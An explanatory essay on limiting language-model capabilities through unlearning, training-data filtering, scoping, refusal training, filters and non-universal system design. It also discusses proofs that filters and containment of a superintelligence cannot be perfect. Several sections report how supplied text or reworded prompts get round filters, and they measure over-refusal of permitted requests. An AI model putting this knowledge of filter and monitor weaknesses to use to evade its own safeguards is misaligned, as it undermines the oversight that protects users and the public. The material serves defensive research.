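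Rathi and Radford had a practical reason for caring about such small pieces of text. GPT-2, an OpenAI model that Radford and others described in 2019, learned from English documents that occasionally quoted a few words of French, such as "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". They say people could still get basic French out of the model by putting suitable text in its input, though nobody had set out to teach it French. A filter that checked only each document's main language would have let those phrases through.

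It is unclear how much of that French came from the input. The input may have brought out what the model had already learned from the scattered phrases, much as the historical-text models had accidentally learned about later events. Any test that gives a filtered model examples in its input has the same uncertainty, because a good score may partly reflect what the filter missed.

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They measured how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For their largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the computation used to train the filtered model. Filtering whole documents instead had a smaller effect, with a figure of about 1/30. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew.

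On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. One model's reply to a user described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The models could repeat medical words that appeared in a question but almost always used them wrongly. Performance on biology fell slightly because medicine and biology share many concepts, and the filter couldn't remove them from one without removing a few from the other. Other subjects showed no effect.

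These exams were closed-book, so they don't show how well the models would have done with a medical textbook in the input. Rathi and Radford think a large enough model might learn the subject from a few examples, perhaps ones it finds with a search tool, and they say filtering shouldn't be the only safeguard. They think filtering would still help in that case, because a model that doesn't know medicine has to work through the supplied material in writing, which gives monitoring software more text to examine.

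Their models are also small by current standards. The trend they found favours the builder, but they warn that it could reverse in much larger models, which may learn from the few passages that a filter misses.

### When supplied knowledge does not help

Other experiments seem to contradict the tiger argument, because putting the removed material in the input had almost no effect. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to remove research abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, in 100 successive requests. Accuracy on the removed material fell from 78.9% to zero, and rose only to 0.01% when they put five examples of that material in the input.

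But this model had lost far more than the abstracts and the code. Xu and colleagues class the result as catastrophic, meaning that performance also collapsed on material the model was supposed to keep. They report the details for a nearly identical run, with the same method and number of requests but slightly gentler training:

| Test | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Material to be kept | 65.5% | 6.2% |
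| Common-sense questions | 73.1% | 19.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 39.6% | 0% |

The common-sense questions have five options, so 19.6% is about what guessing would give. A model in this state can't use supplied text on any subject, so its failure isn't evidence about whether a builder can remove one subject and leave a working product. The unlearning also hadn't destroyed the knowledge permanently, since a short period of retraining on the removed material brought accuracy back to 78.21%.

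*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence that removal can stop a model from using supplied facts. The researchers used life stories of invented authors, which could not have been in any model's original training data. They trained two models on the stories, used several unlearning methods to remove 5% of them, and then asked the models about the removed authors with and without the relevant sentence in the input. A third model marked the answers right or wrong, and its marks matched a human marker's on 97.5% of a sample of 120.

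The table shows the share of correct answers for three of the methods, and a general score for material the models were supposed to keep. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Model | Closed-book | Open-book | Material to be kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Gemma-2B-IT | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| UNDIAL | Gemma-2B-IT | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| RMU | Gemma-2B-IT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| NPO | Qwen3-8B | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
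| UNDIAL | Qwen3-8B | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| RMU | Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The models treated with RMU almost never gave the right answer, even though it was in the input. Models treated with NPO or UNDIAL usually could use the supplied sentence. The RMU models did about as well as these on other material, so the damage was confined to the removed authors and their stories. One question asked where an author called Hina Ameen grew up, and the input said Karachi. The RMU version of Gemma replied with a string of meaningless syllables, while the NPO version answered fluently that she grew up in Tokyo.

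The way RMU works explains this. It pushes the model's internal activations for text on the topic to be removed towards a random direction, and is meant to keep the activations for other text unchanged. The model processes text in the prompt through the same activations, so if training has scrambled its response to a sentence, it can't use that sentence even when the prompt supplies it.

This is much like what circuit breaking did to the filtered biology models. In both cases, the model did worse with the material supplied than a model that had never been trained on the subject, since the models that O'Brien and colleagues had only filtered read the supplied abstracts without trouble. A builder can therefore go beyond removing the knowledge and train the model to mishandle the subject when it comes up. Shumailov and colleagues had assumed that removal could at most produce a model equivalent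 to one that never saw the material.

The reach of that protection is less clear. The supplied sentences about Hina Ameen used her name and closely matched the text that the model had learned to mishandle. When Peng and colleagues reworded the sentence for another author, or split the fact into clues, the RMU model still failed, but they show this for only one question, and the wording kept the author's name. Tigers would be a harder test, because a user can describe one without using the word, entirely in terms of things the model is meant to understand. A builder who relies on this kind of damage should test it with descriptions in unfamiliar terms as well as with the original documents.

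### Why a builder might want supplied facts to work

Peng and colleagues regard RMU's result as a fault. They consider a company that must delete a copyrighted book or someone's personal records from its model. The book's owner may still want to paste in a chapter and ask for a summary, and the person may want help with a form that contains their own address. The company has no reason to prevent either use. If the model produces nonsense whenever the address appears, the person who requested the deletion gets a worse product.

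Their remedy adds a third part to the quantity that unlearning tries to make small:

−a × F + b × R + c × C

C measures how much the model's answers differ from the original model's when the facts are supplied. Keeping C small teaches the model to treat supplied facts as it did before. Adding C raised RMU's open-book score from 0.00 to 0.99 on Gemma-2B-IT and from 0.05 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B, while its closed-book score rose by only 0.01 on each. With NPO, the change undid slightly more of the knowledge removal, raising closed-book scores by 0.06 on both models.

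A developer can choose almost independently whether a model remembers a subject and whether it can use facts about that subject when a user supplies them. Two models with identical closed-book scores may therefore behave in opposite ways when given the facts. A developer's claim to have "removed" a subject is incomplete until they say whether they intended to remove the model's recall, its ability to use supplied facts, or both, and an open-book test is the way to check.

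Developers who are worried about misuse may also want supplied knowledge to work for some users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could host a filtered model and connect it to a database on the sensitive subject only when a trusted user is logged in. The model's ability to use supplied knowledge, which lets a stranger get round the filter, would then let the company give trusted users useful answers. Rathi and Radford instead propose keeping two models, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for trusted users. Their results suggest that a developer could make the complete model fairly cheaply by training the filtered one on the missing material.

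### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

The discussion so far concerns users who supply knowledge the model lacks. But a model may still hold the knowledge even if its answers don't show it. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) finds that existing unlearning methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model generally.

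A user who supplies missing knowledge must already have it, so the restriction keeps out anyone who doesn't. If the knowledge is only hidden in the model, the restriction gives no such protection, because the user may get knowledge from the model that they never had.

A tester can distinguish knowledge supplied in the input from knowledge already in the model by comparing the answer with the input. If the input contains the rule that the cipher moves each letter three places and the model decodes a message, the model has used what it was given. If the input contains only the fact that Caesar wrote in code, and the model moves the letters back by three, the number three came from the model. Invented material, such as the life of Hina Ameen, makes the comparison easier because the tester knows exactly where the model could have learned each fact. For real subjects, the tester needs a matched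 model that certainly was never trained on the material, which is one reason O'Brien and colleagues released theirs.

### What the user has to bring

Removing knowledge from a model changes what a user must have before the model becomes useful. A person could ask the complete model a vague question and get an answer, but to use the filtered model they need the right abstract, which means knowing that it exists and that it bears on their problem. In the tiger example, the user has to add only one sentence, so the restriction is worth very little. For a subject made up of thousands of unconnected facts, the user may need a whole library and the judgement to pick out the relevant page.

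A search tool can remove much of this burden by finding the page for the user. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the user could then have searched without the model, so the model adds less than it seems to. This holds for a fact found in one place, but less well for an answer spread across thirty papers that the user couldn't follow, because a capable model is good at reading and combining them. A builder who filters the training text and then connects the model to the open web should therefore run the open-book test with the search tool switched on.

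Removing knowledge is most useful when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can't recall the copies or keep a separate filter around them, but every copy will have the same gap in its knowledge. The gap also survives ordinary use better than most safeguards do. Companies often train a downloaded model further on their own documents, and when O'Brien and colleagues imitated this by training filtered models on encyclopedia articles, the models did not improve on the removed subject.

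Someone can still supply the missing knowledge by collecting enough text to retrain the model or by including the right text in the prompt. The developer of a model whose weights are published cannot prevent either. On a hosted service, the developer controls the weights and sees every input, so it has a chance to block the text.

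## Refusals and filters as a restriction

A developer that hosts its own model can leave all of the model's abilities in place and try to control how people use them. It can train the model to refuse some requests, put filters around it, or give different users different permissions. Success then depends on whether the model or the filter recognises a forbidden request, however the user words it. Filters can also back up unlearning, as Shumailov and colleagues recommended.

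### Training a model to stay within a purpose

Shopping assistants have given customers coding advice. To find out how well a builder can prevent this, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared six methods of scoping on three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. In each experiment they permitted some tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and chose others for the model to refuse. They normally used 2,048 training examples of each. The methods were:

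- **System prompt.** The prompt tells the model to answer only requests related to the permitted tasks and to reply "I cannot answer that" to everything else. The other methods use this prompt too.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to give the right answer to permitted requests and the fixed refusal to others.
- **Preference training.** The model sees an answer and a refusal for each request and learns to prefer the appropriate one.
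- **Probe.** A small separate network reads the model's internal signals and decides whether to accept the request.
- **Circuit breaking.** This is the method that O'Brien and colleagues added to their filtered biology models, here applied to the requests that the model should refuse.
- **Fine-tuning followed by circuit breaking.**

The table shows two experiments on one of the models, Mistral-7B. The first permitted six kinds of language task, such as summarising articles and writing story endings, and used mathematics and program execution as examples of requests to refuse. The second swapped the two groups. "Unfamiliar" requests belonged to neither group and included general ones such as writing a recipe.

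| Method | Language tasks permitted: permitted requests refused | Language tasks permitted: unfamiliar requests refused | Maths and programs permitted: permitted requests refused | Maths and programs permitted: unfamiliar requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |
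| Circuit breaking | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breaking | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |

With the system prompt alone, the model refused 70% of the mathematics and program requests in the first experiment and 33% of the language requests in the second. Every other method refused at least 95% of requests of the kinds used in training. Unfamiliar kinds were much harder to refuse. In the first experiment, fine-tuning did worse on them than the system prompt alone, perhaps because the model had learned to recognise only two kinds of forbidden request. Fine-tuning did better in the second experiment, where the model had six kinds to learn from.

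The permitted tasks also differed between those experiments, but Yunis and colleagues saw the same pattern when they kept the permitted task fixed and varied only the refusal examples. Circuit breaking did relatively well when the examples covered only a few kinds, and fine-tuning was much stronger when they were diverse. A builder usually can't list everything users might ask for, so the variety of examples may matter more than the number. Most of the methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples.

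Fine-tuning also improved performance on the permitted tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, it raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.46 in the first experiment and from 0.15 to 0.26 in the second, while circuit breaking left the scores about the same. Circuit breaking also produces strange refusals. When asked for a letter to the user's younger self, one model repeated "words" and "TV" over and over. The method was also hard to tune, because small changes in training length could change the results a great deal. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless the refusal examples lack variety.

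They also tried prompts written to get round the restrictions. Circuit breaking and the probe generally held up better than fine-tuning or the system prompt, but they write that none of the methods was "even close to perfect".

One of the permitted tasks, program execution, shows a different limit of scoping. The input describes a function, and the model computes its result. A model scoped to this task is an interpreter, so a user who describes a new function is making a permitted request. This also applies to some extent to an assistant that is allowed to "help with spreadsheets" or "follow the customer's formatting instructions". Scoping can restrict what a model computes only if the permitted purpose doesn't include carrying out whatever instructions a user provides.

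### Requests that resemble permitted ones

Many builders rely on the system prompt because it requires no training. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to turn each of several models into 21 assistants with narrow purposes, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. They asked each assistant questions within its purpose and 3,351 harmless factual questions outside it. They then reworded the outside questions to resemble permitted requests and asked them again.

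| Model | Permitted questions accepted | Plainly off-topic questions refused | Off-topic questions resembling permitted ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

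The system prompt worked far better on the best commercial models than on the small models that Yunis and colleagues tested a year earlier, but its effectiveness still varied enormously between models. Qwen-3 refused nearly all the plainly off-topic questions but fewer than a third of the others, so a test with only plainly off-topic questions can mislead. Lei and colleagues caution that even a high score on their harder test isn't enough to show that an assistant will stay within its purpose.

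A reminder of the system prompt, placed after the user's text, raised Llama-3.3's refusals on the harder questions from 4% to 85%, and the model still accepted 98% of permitted questions. The same reminder cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of permitted questions from 97% to 57%. A builder who adds such a reminder has to measure again how often their own model accepts forbidden questions and how often it refuses permitted ones.

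Another approach needs no examples of forbidden requests. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, record how a model processes permitted texts and flag anything it processes differently. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that translates the model's internal signals into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They note the ten most active features in each layer and count how often one feature follows another from one layer to the next. A request that produces unusual sequences is probably out of scope.

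Shaheen and Mendelson tested an early version of the method on 12 pairs of permitted and out-of-scope data. Given one text of each kind, it ranked the out-of-scope text as more unusual about 92% of the time on average, compared with 84% when it ignored the sequences. It did much worse on a collection of requests divided into 150 narrow purposes, at least with the smaller of the two models they used. They think this is because the features are too broad, so many different requests activate the same ones. A banking assistant could probably recognise a poem as out of scope this way, but it might not distinguish two similar procedures when the builder wants to permit only one.

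### Rice's theorem

The simplest filter looks for features of the text itself, such as the word "cipher". A user can describe a shift cipher without that word, so a builder would prefer a filter based on what the text means. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls the first kind of filter syntactic and the second semantic. If the text describes a procedure, a semantic filter has to determine what that procedure computes.

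No filter that judges procedures by what they do can be right about every procedure. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no program can always decide correctly whether the results of another program have a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, and a filter can easily check whether the text contains a certain word.

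The proof for the shift cipher is short. Suppose there were a perfect test that takes any program and answers whether it correctly decodes every message in the cipher. Choose any program P and any input x, and write a new program, Q, that does two things when it receives a message:

1. Run P on x and ignore the result.
2. Decode the message and print it.

If P stops on x, Q goes on to step 2 and decodes every message. If P runs forever, Q never reaches step 2 and prints nothing. Anyone could therefore find out whether P stops on x by writing Q and giving it to the perfect test. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so there can be no perfect test.

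Glukhov and colleagues apply the theorem to language models, which can receive programs as input and write them as output. A developer may want to block programs according to what they do. The researchers conclude that no filter on inputs or outputs can do this reliably, because no general method can sort every program into permitted and forbidden. They prove separately that, for outputs of limited length, a filter must permit everything or nothing if the model follows instructions precisely and the filter doesn't know how the recipient will interpret the text.

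### The containment argument

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same kind of proof to a much larger problem. It considers a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person, which runs a program R on data D about the state of the world. To contain the machine, a control system has to stop R from running when it would harm people and let it run otherwise, so it needs a test, Harm(R, D), that always gives the right answer.

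If a test could decide whether any given program will harm people, it could also solve the halting problem. For any Turing machine T and input I, one can write a program that first runs T on I and then performs an action known to harm people. Running T is harmless because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world, so the program is harmful if and only if T halts. Since no algorithm can solve the halting problem, Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that none can solve the containment problem in general.

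This depends on how they define containment. A control system that refuses to run anything it can't prove harmless will prevent every harm, but it doesn't meet their definition because it also stops harmless programs, which they would regard as giving up much of the machine's benefit. The proof also concerns a single test that works for every possible program. It doesn't show that any particular program is unpredictable, and they point out that people can predict whether many programs will halt.

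### Working with an imperfect filter

A builder can therefore avoid the theorem's limit by letting the filter block too much. In the cipher proof, a filter could block Q because it contains a decoder. This would be a mistake only if P ran forever, but then Q would never print a result, so nobody would lose anything. In practice, blocking too much also stops harmless uses. For example, a rule against anything that moves letters through the alphabet would also block a child's word puzzle.

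When running time is limited, a filter can also find out what a program does with one message by running it. If a system stops every program after 10,000 steps, the filter needs to run the program for at most 10,000 steps. An output filter on a language model similarly checks the finished answer, so it doesn't have to predict it. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a filter, but the filter still has to interpret the answer correctly.

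Even with a step limit, a filter could never check what a program does with every possible message by trying them all. There are 26¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 letters, or about 3 × 10¹⁴¹. The filter would need to analyze the program's structure instead, which is easier in programming languages designed for such checking.

Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited inputs and memory, but they argue that it is still hard in practice to work out what programs do. Their example is antivirus software, which has to recognise programs whose authors are trying to disguise them. The comparison is fair, but it also supports the builder, because companies still find antivirus software worth having even though it misses some viruses.

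A builder usually needs a low failure rate, and no theorem about perfect tests rules that out. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. They also observe that people run billions of programs on connected machines without proof that any is safe, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligent machine, where one error could be catastrophic. A small error rate is good enough for an AI shop assistant that must not decode ciphers.

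### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter that could work in principle may still be too expensive to run. In Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the main theorem concerns filters on a model's input and makes four assumptions:

- The filter is separate from the model. Its developers can send the model prompts and study the answers, but can't see its weights.
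- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter has to let harmless prompts through, and there are many different harmless prompts.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that someone can lock quickly but that take a set amount of computing to open. Cryptographers have proposed several, but their security rests on unproven assumptions.

Under these assumptions, there are models for which no such filter works, because some prompts make the model produce harmful output and the filter can't distinguish them from harmless ones. A second theorem covers filters that read the output. When the harm an answer will do is very hard to judge, in some cases even a filter with more computing power than the model can't detect it.

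This is more relevant to real products than Rice's theorem because it doesn't require unlimited memory or endless programs. Developers tend to use filters much smaller than the models they guard. Ball and colleagues mention Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta with about 12 billion weights. A larger filter would cost more and make users wait longer for an answer.

The theorem proves only that such models exist, not that they are common. Ball and colleagues argue that this is enough because a filter imposed by an outsider, such as a regulator, should work for any model. A developer filtering its own model needs the filter to work only for that model. It can also look at the model's weights and internal signals, as the probe and the method of Shaheen and Mendelson do, so the first assumption doesn't hold. The theorem is therefore not an objection to such filters, but this doesn't prove that they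 work. For regulators, Ball and colleagues conclude that an auditing body should have access to the model's weights.

### The cost of errors

The rarer forbidden requests are, the lower a filter's rate of wrongly blocking harmless requests needs to be. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are forbidden, and its filter blocks 95% of forbidden requests and only 0.1% of harmless ones. The filter blocks 95 forbidden requests and misses 5, but it also blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. More than 99% of the requests it blocks are therefore harmless.

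Whether this is acceptable depends on the subject. If the forbidden function is decoding ciphers, annoying 10,000 customers to stop 95 probably isn't worth it. If one forbidden answer could do serious damage, wrongly blocking 10,000 requests in 10 million may be acceptable, and the five that got through matter more. The scoping methods would refuse far too many permitted requests for this service. A probe that wrongly refuses 4% of them, its better result in the table, would turn away about 400,000 people.

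A second check can reduce the number of harmless requests that a service blocks. Suppose a slower, more careful filter examines only the roughly 10,095 requests that the first one flagged, again catches 95% of the forbidden ones, and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. If the two filters make independent errors, the service now blocks about 90 forbidden requests and 100 harmless ones. Because the second filter examines only about one request in a thousand, the developer can make it as large as the model itself without using much more computation overall. However, about 10 forbidden requests now get through instead of 5, and the second filter never receives those that the first one missed.

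Repeated attempts also make a filter less effective. If a filter blocks 95% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer suspends the account after the first blocked request, the chance falls to 5%, because the first attempt has to succeed. But with the first filter alone, nearly all the suspended users would be innocent. Suspending accounts becomes reasonable only after a second check, and even then about half of the blocked requests in this example are harmless.

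Glukhov and colleagues recommend such measures. They argue that developers should treat unwanted outputs as a computer security problem, where perfect detection is often impossible and people rely on access controls and user monitoring.

### Different safeguards for different users

A filter that reads only the text can't distinguish a security engineer testing her company's network from an intruder who asks the same question. The developer may be able to if it knows who they are. Anthropic now offers one model with two sets of safeguards. According to its *System Card* (1 September 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with different safeguards.

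Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes Anthropic as saying that Mythos 5.1 is available only through "trusted access programs" and that its safeguards are meant to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The technology site tbreak reports that access was at first limited to a set of US organisations.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same underlying model, so a claim that Fable 5.1 "cannot" do one of the blocked tasks can only be about its safeguards. No open-book test is needed to show that the model has the ability. Offering two versions should also reduce the harm from wrongly blocked requests. Biologists and security specialists are the most likely to ask legitimate questions that look dangerous, and moving some of them to a version designed for their work lets the developer keep a stricter filter for everyone else. But the developer then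 depends on choosing trustworthy users and keeping their accounts secure.

The earlier Claude Fable 5 passed certain higher-risk requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of answering them itself, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This also reduced the effect of errors, because a user whose harmless question the filter had wrongly flagged could still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

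Axios reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Because this claim is about the weaker model's capability, a supplied procedure matters again here. To judge this kind of safeguard, a tester should give the weaker model the missing steps and see how far it gets.

### Reducing what the model can compute

All these safeguards leave the ability in the model's weights. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues object to this in *No More, No Less* (2026) and propose that a developer give each request only as much of the model's computing ability as it needs. They take the idea from computer security, where the principle of least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its task requires.

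Their method changes the large tables of weights by which a model transforms its internal signals. They approximate each table, W, by a sum of simpler tables, each made from one column *b* and one row *a*. At setting g, the model uses only the first g of them:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

A lower g shrinks the range of results the table can produce. The developer can raise it again for the next request, since nothing has been deleted. To keep the lower settings usable, Rauba and colleagues train the model at both the full setting and a randomly chosen lower one in every step. They report that the method can suppress chosen abilities with limited damage to others.

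This restriction is stronger than a refusal, because at a low setting the model may be unable to do the task even when it does not refuse. But the setting still has to be chosen, and a monitor that chooses it from the text of the request has the same difficulty as a filter in recognising a forbidden procedure. Choosing it by type of user avoids that difficulty but gives everyone in a group the same limits. A low setting may also remove a skill but leave the simpler operations behind it, as with the calculator that had no multiplication but could still add and repeat. The developer would have to run an open-book test at each setting to find out whether a user could rebuild the skill from what remained.

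## Building a system that cannot run supplied programs

Withholding knowledge, training a model to refuse and adding filters all leave the model able to interpret a procedure supplied as input. A builder can instead try to remove this ability from the whole system. An interpreter needs input that can express rules, steps that depend on those rules, and repetition with enough memory to store intermediate results. Removing any one of these is enough, but each removal also takes something useful away from users.

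| What the builder removes | A system without it | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Input that can express rules | A menu with three buttons and a box for an order number | Any request the designer didn't foresee |
| Steps that depend on those rules | A program that displays a file without acting on it | Formulas, templates and formatting instructions |
| Repetition with memory | A form that adds a delivery charge to one price | Totals, searches and sorting, where the number of steps depends on the data |

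The first two are easy to confuse. Turing encoded a machine's whole table of rules as one long number, so a box that accepts digits could in principle accept a program. The shop's order box is safe because the software only looks up the number.

Repetition is hard to remove because users can supply it too. A user can copy each result into the next request by hand, or write a short script that does so. A limit on repetition therefore has to cover a user's whole series of requests.

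### Confinement, viruses and appliances

Computer designers faced versions of this problem long before language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else owns. The program might do its job but also pass the data to its owner. Lampson listed six kinds of leak. Some were obvious, such as writing to the owner's files, and others were subtle. For example, the program could encode some of the data in the amount it charges, since the owner has to see the bill.

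Lampson's first rule was that a confined program must keep no information from one call to the next. If it also never calls another program, it can't leak, but Lampson thought such isolation impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can pass information out. He therefore allowed calls if the customer trusts the called program or confines it too.

These rules limit only where data can go, so a confined program can still compute anything. But the rule about calls applies directly to restricted models. If a restricted assistant can call an unrestricted tool, its users can use the tool's functions too.

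Fred Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) dealt more directly with interpretation. Cohen defined a virus as a program that changes other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Viruses can spread widely when users share information, pass on what they receive, and can run it as a program. Cohen saw no fundamental difference between data and programs, since an interpreter runs text that someone edited as data. In five authorized trial attacks on a Unix system, he gained full control in under an hour each time without exploiting any technical flaw.

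Cohen had argued in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) that no program can recognise every virus, so he also looked for systems in which viruses could not spread. One was a system with "fixed first order functionality", where nobody can alter a program and no information can affect a decision. His example of a limited system has one function, displaying a file. He thought that this might suit a fixed database or a mail system, but that almost any system useful for science or software development would need general interpretation.

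An interpreter that never changes can still run whatever programs people write for it, as in Cohen's examples of the programming languages LISP, APL and Basic. The same is true of a language model whose weights users can't alter. For systems between the two extremes, Cohen said that whether infection is possible depends on which functions they permit. He didn't know whether any set of functions could prevent infection and still do more than a fixed system.

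Doctorow (2011), in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk prompted by disputes over copyright, explained the same difficulty in terms of regulation. A law can ban hands-free phones from cars because a car without one is still a car. Banning spreadsheets from computers is different, Doctorow said, because nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes. He argued that a computer sold as an "appliance" is a complete computer with added software that stops the owner from running other programs.

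A model that can perform a task but refuses to, or is blocked by a filter, is much like Doctorow's appliance. But the appliance's owner has it at home and can study or alter the supervising software, while the user of a hosted model can't reach the filter. His prediction that bans on particular instructions will be "wholly ineffective" is therefore more convincing for models that people can download.

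### Approved software and separate data

One response is to let a computer run only programs on an approved list. Doctorow mentions PCs that start only approved operating systems, and a Nintendo games console that disables itself if it detects that someone has altered its software. Such a list restricts what a computer does only if no approved program is an interpreter. Users of an approved spreadsheet program, for example, can write formulas without adding any software. A language model is a single approved program, and everything users type into it counts as data.

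Designers can also try to keep code and data apart by marking some files as programs and letting the computer only read the rest. This fails on a general-purpose system because, as Cohen explained, a program that can read a file can also act on what it reads. Enforcing the difference between reading and running therefore requires limiting interpretation. The separation is even harder with a language model, because instructions and data usually arrive as one stretch of text.

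### A language in which every program stops

The remaining response is to use a programming language that isn't universal. Suppose a language has variables that hold whole numbers, and commands to set a variable to 0, copy one variable to another, and add 1. It can also repeat a group of commands, but the program must state the number of repetitions before the loop starts, and nothing inside the loop can change it. This program multiplies *a* by *b*:

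```
total = 0
repeat b times:
    repeat a times:
        add 1 to total
```

Every program in this language stops. A group of commands without a loop finishes after a fixed number of steps. A loop runs such a group a fixed number of times, so it finishes too, and so do loops inside loops. The language therefore can't be universal, since a universal machine must be able to run programs that never stop.

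Most useful functions are still available. The language has no command for subtraction, but this program finds the number before *x*:

```
result = 0
next = 0
repeat x times:
    result = next
    add 1 to next
```

When *x* is 3, the result goes from 0 to 1 to 2. Repeating the procedure subtracts larger numbers, and subtraction makes it possible to compare two numbers. If the language can also store lists, it can sort ten numbers by making nine passes and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. It can decode a shift cipher with one loop that runs once per letter. A builder who chose this language to prevent users from decoding ciphers would fail, even though the system isn't universal.

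The language does lack an interpreter for its own programs, which seems important here. Suppose every program has a number, and a program called *run* takes two numbers, *p* and *x*, and gives the output of program *p* on input *x*. Someone could then write a program that takes *x* and outputs *run*(*x*, *x*) + 1. If this program's number is *d*, its output on input *d* is *run*(*d*, *d*) + 1. But *run*(*d*, *d*) is by definition that same output, so the output would have to be one more than itself.

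Adding a time limit gets round this. A programmer can write an interpreter that also takes a number T and uses the loop "repeat T times: carry out the next step of the supplied program". The language allows this loop, and the interpreter can run any program for T steps. If a supplied program needs 10,000 steps to decode a message, the user can set T to a million. Real computers run for only a limited time anyway, so the user loses very little.

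Programs that are guaranteed to stop can still run for a very long time. If *x* starts at 1 and a loop doubles it 100 times by repeatedly adding 1, the program takes more than 10³⁰ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

*Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue by the writer Gwern Branwen, mentions research on languages like this, which their designers have proved not to be universal. It can be much easier to prove that a program in such a language stops, or that it uses a limited amount of memory. But even for these languages, no test can decide for every program whether it decodes every message correctly, because such a test could again be used to solve the halting problem.

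To make multiplication unavailable, a designer has to remove much more. The catalogue's example is Presburger arithmetic, a formal system for statements about whole numbers that has addition but no multiplication. It can express 3 times *x* as *x* + *x* + *x*, but like the calculator that couldn't repeat an instruction, it can't express "add *x*, *y* times". It also can't add up a list unless someone writes out a sum of the right length.

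### Universal by accident

Designers can also make a system universal by accident. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists many examples, including the card game Magic: The Gathering and the image format SVG. Animations in Microsoft PowerPoint can carry out any computation if someone keeps clicking on the only active item. The part of a processor that manages memory can compute anything from carefully arranged tables, without the processor executing any instructions. Separating code from data can fail in this way too.

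Several of these proofs rely on Rule 110, which shows how simple a universal system can be. The rule operates on a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. It becomes 0 if the three cells read 111, 100 or 000, and 1 otherwise. With a long enough row and the right starting pattern, this can carry out any computation. A system that can apply this eight-case rule repeatedly to a growing row of cells is therefore universal.

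The catalogue describes several warning signs. One is any feature that searches for text and replaces it, including templates and abbreviations. Others are items that change according to their neighbours, as spreadsheet cells do, and operations whose running time depends on the data. It also quotes the computer scientist Christopher Langton, who studied simple machines that move around a grid and mark its squares. Such a machine has only a fixed memory unless it can come across its own earlier marks, in which case it may be universal. A language model that reads its own output may be universal for the same reason.

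A size limit can keep accidental universality from mattering much. The image format JPEG XL can also run Rule 110, but it seems to divide pictures into squares of at most 1,024 pixels a side, which severely limits the computation. Many of the other examples are too slow or awkward to be useful. They matter most to a builder who relies on the claim that *no* input can make a system compute something. The lack of a known method only weakly supports that claim, since it took 14 years to prove that one of Langton's machines, which follows only two rules, is universal.

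### Separate services instead of one general system

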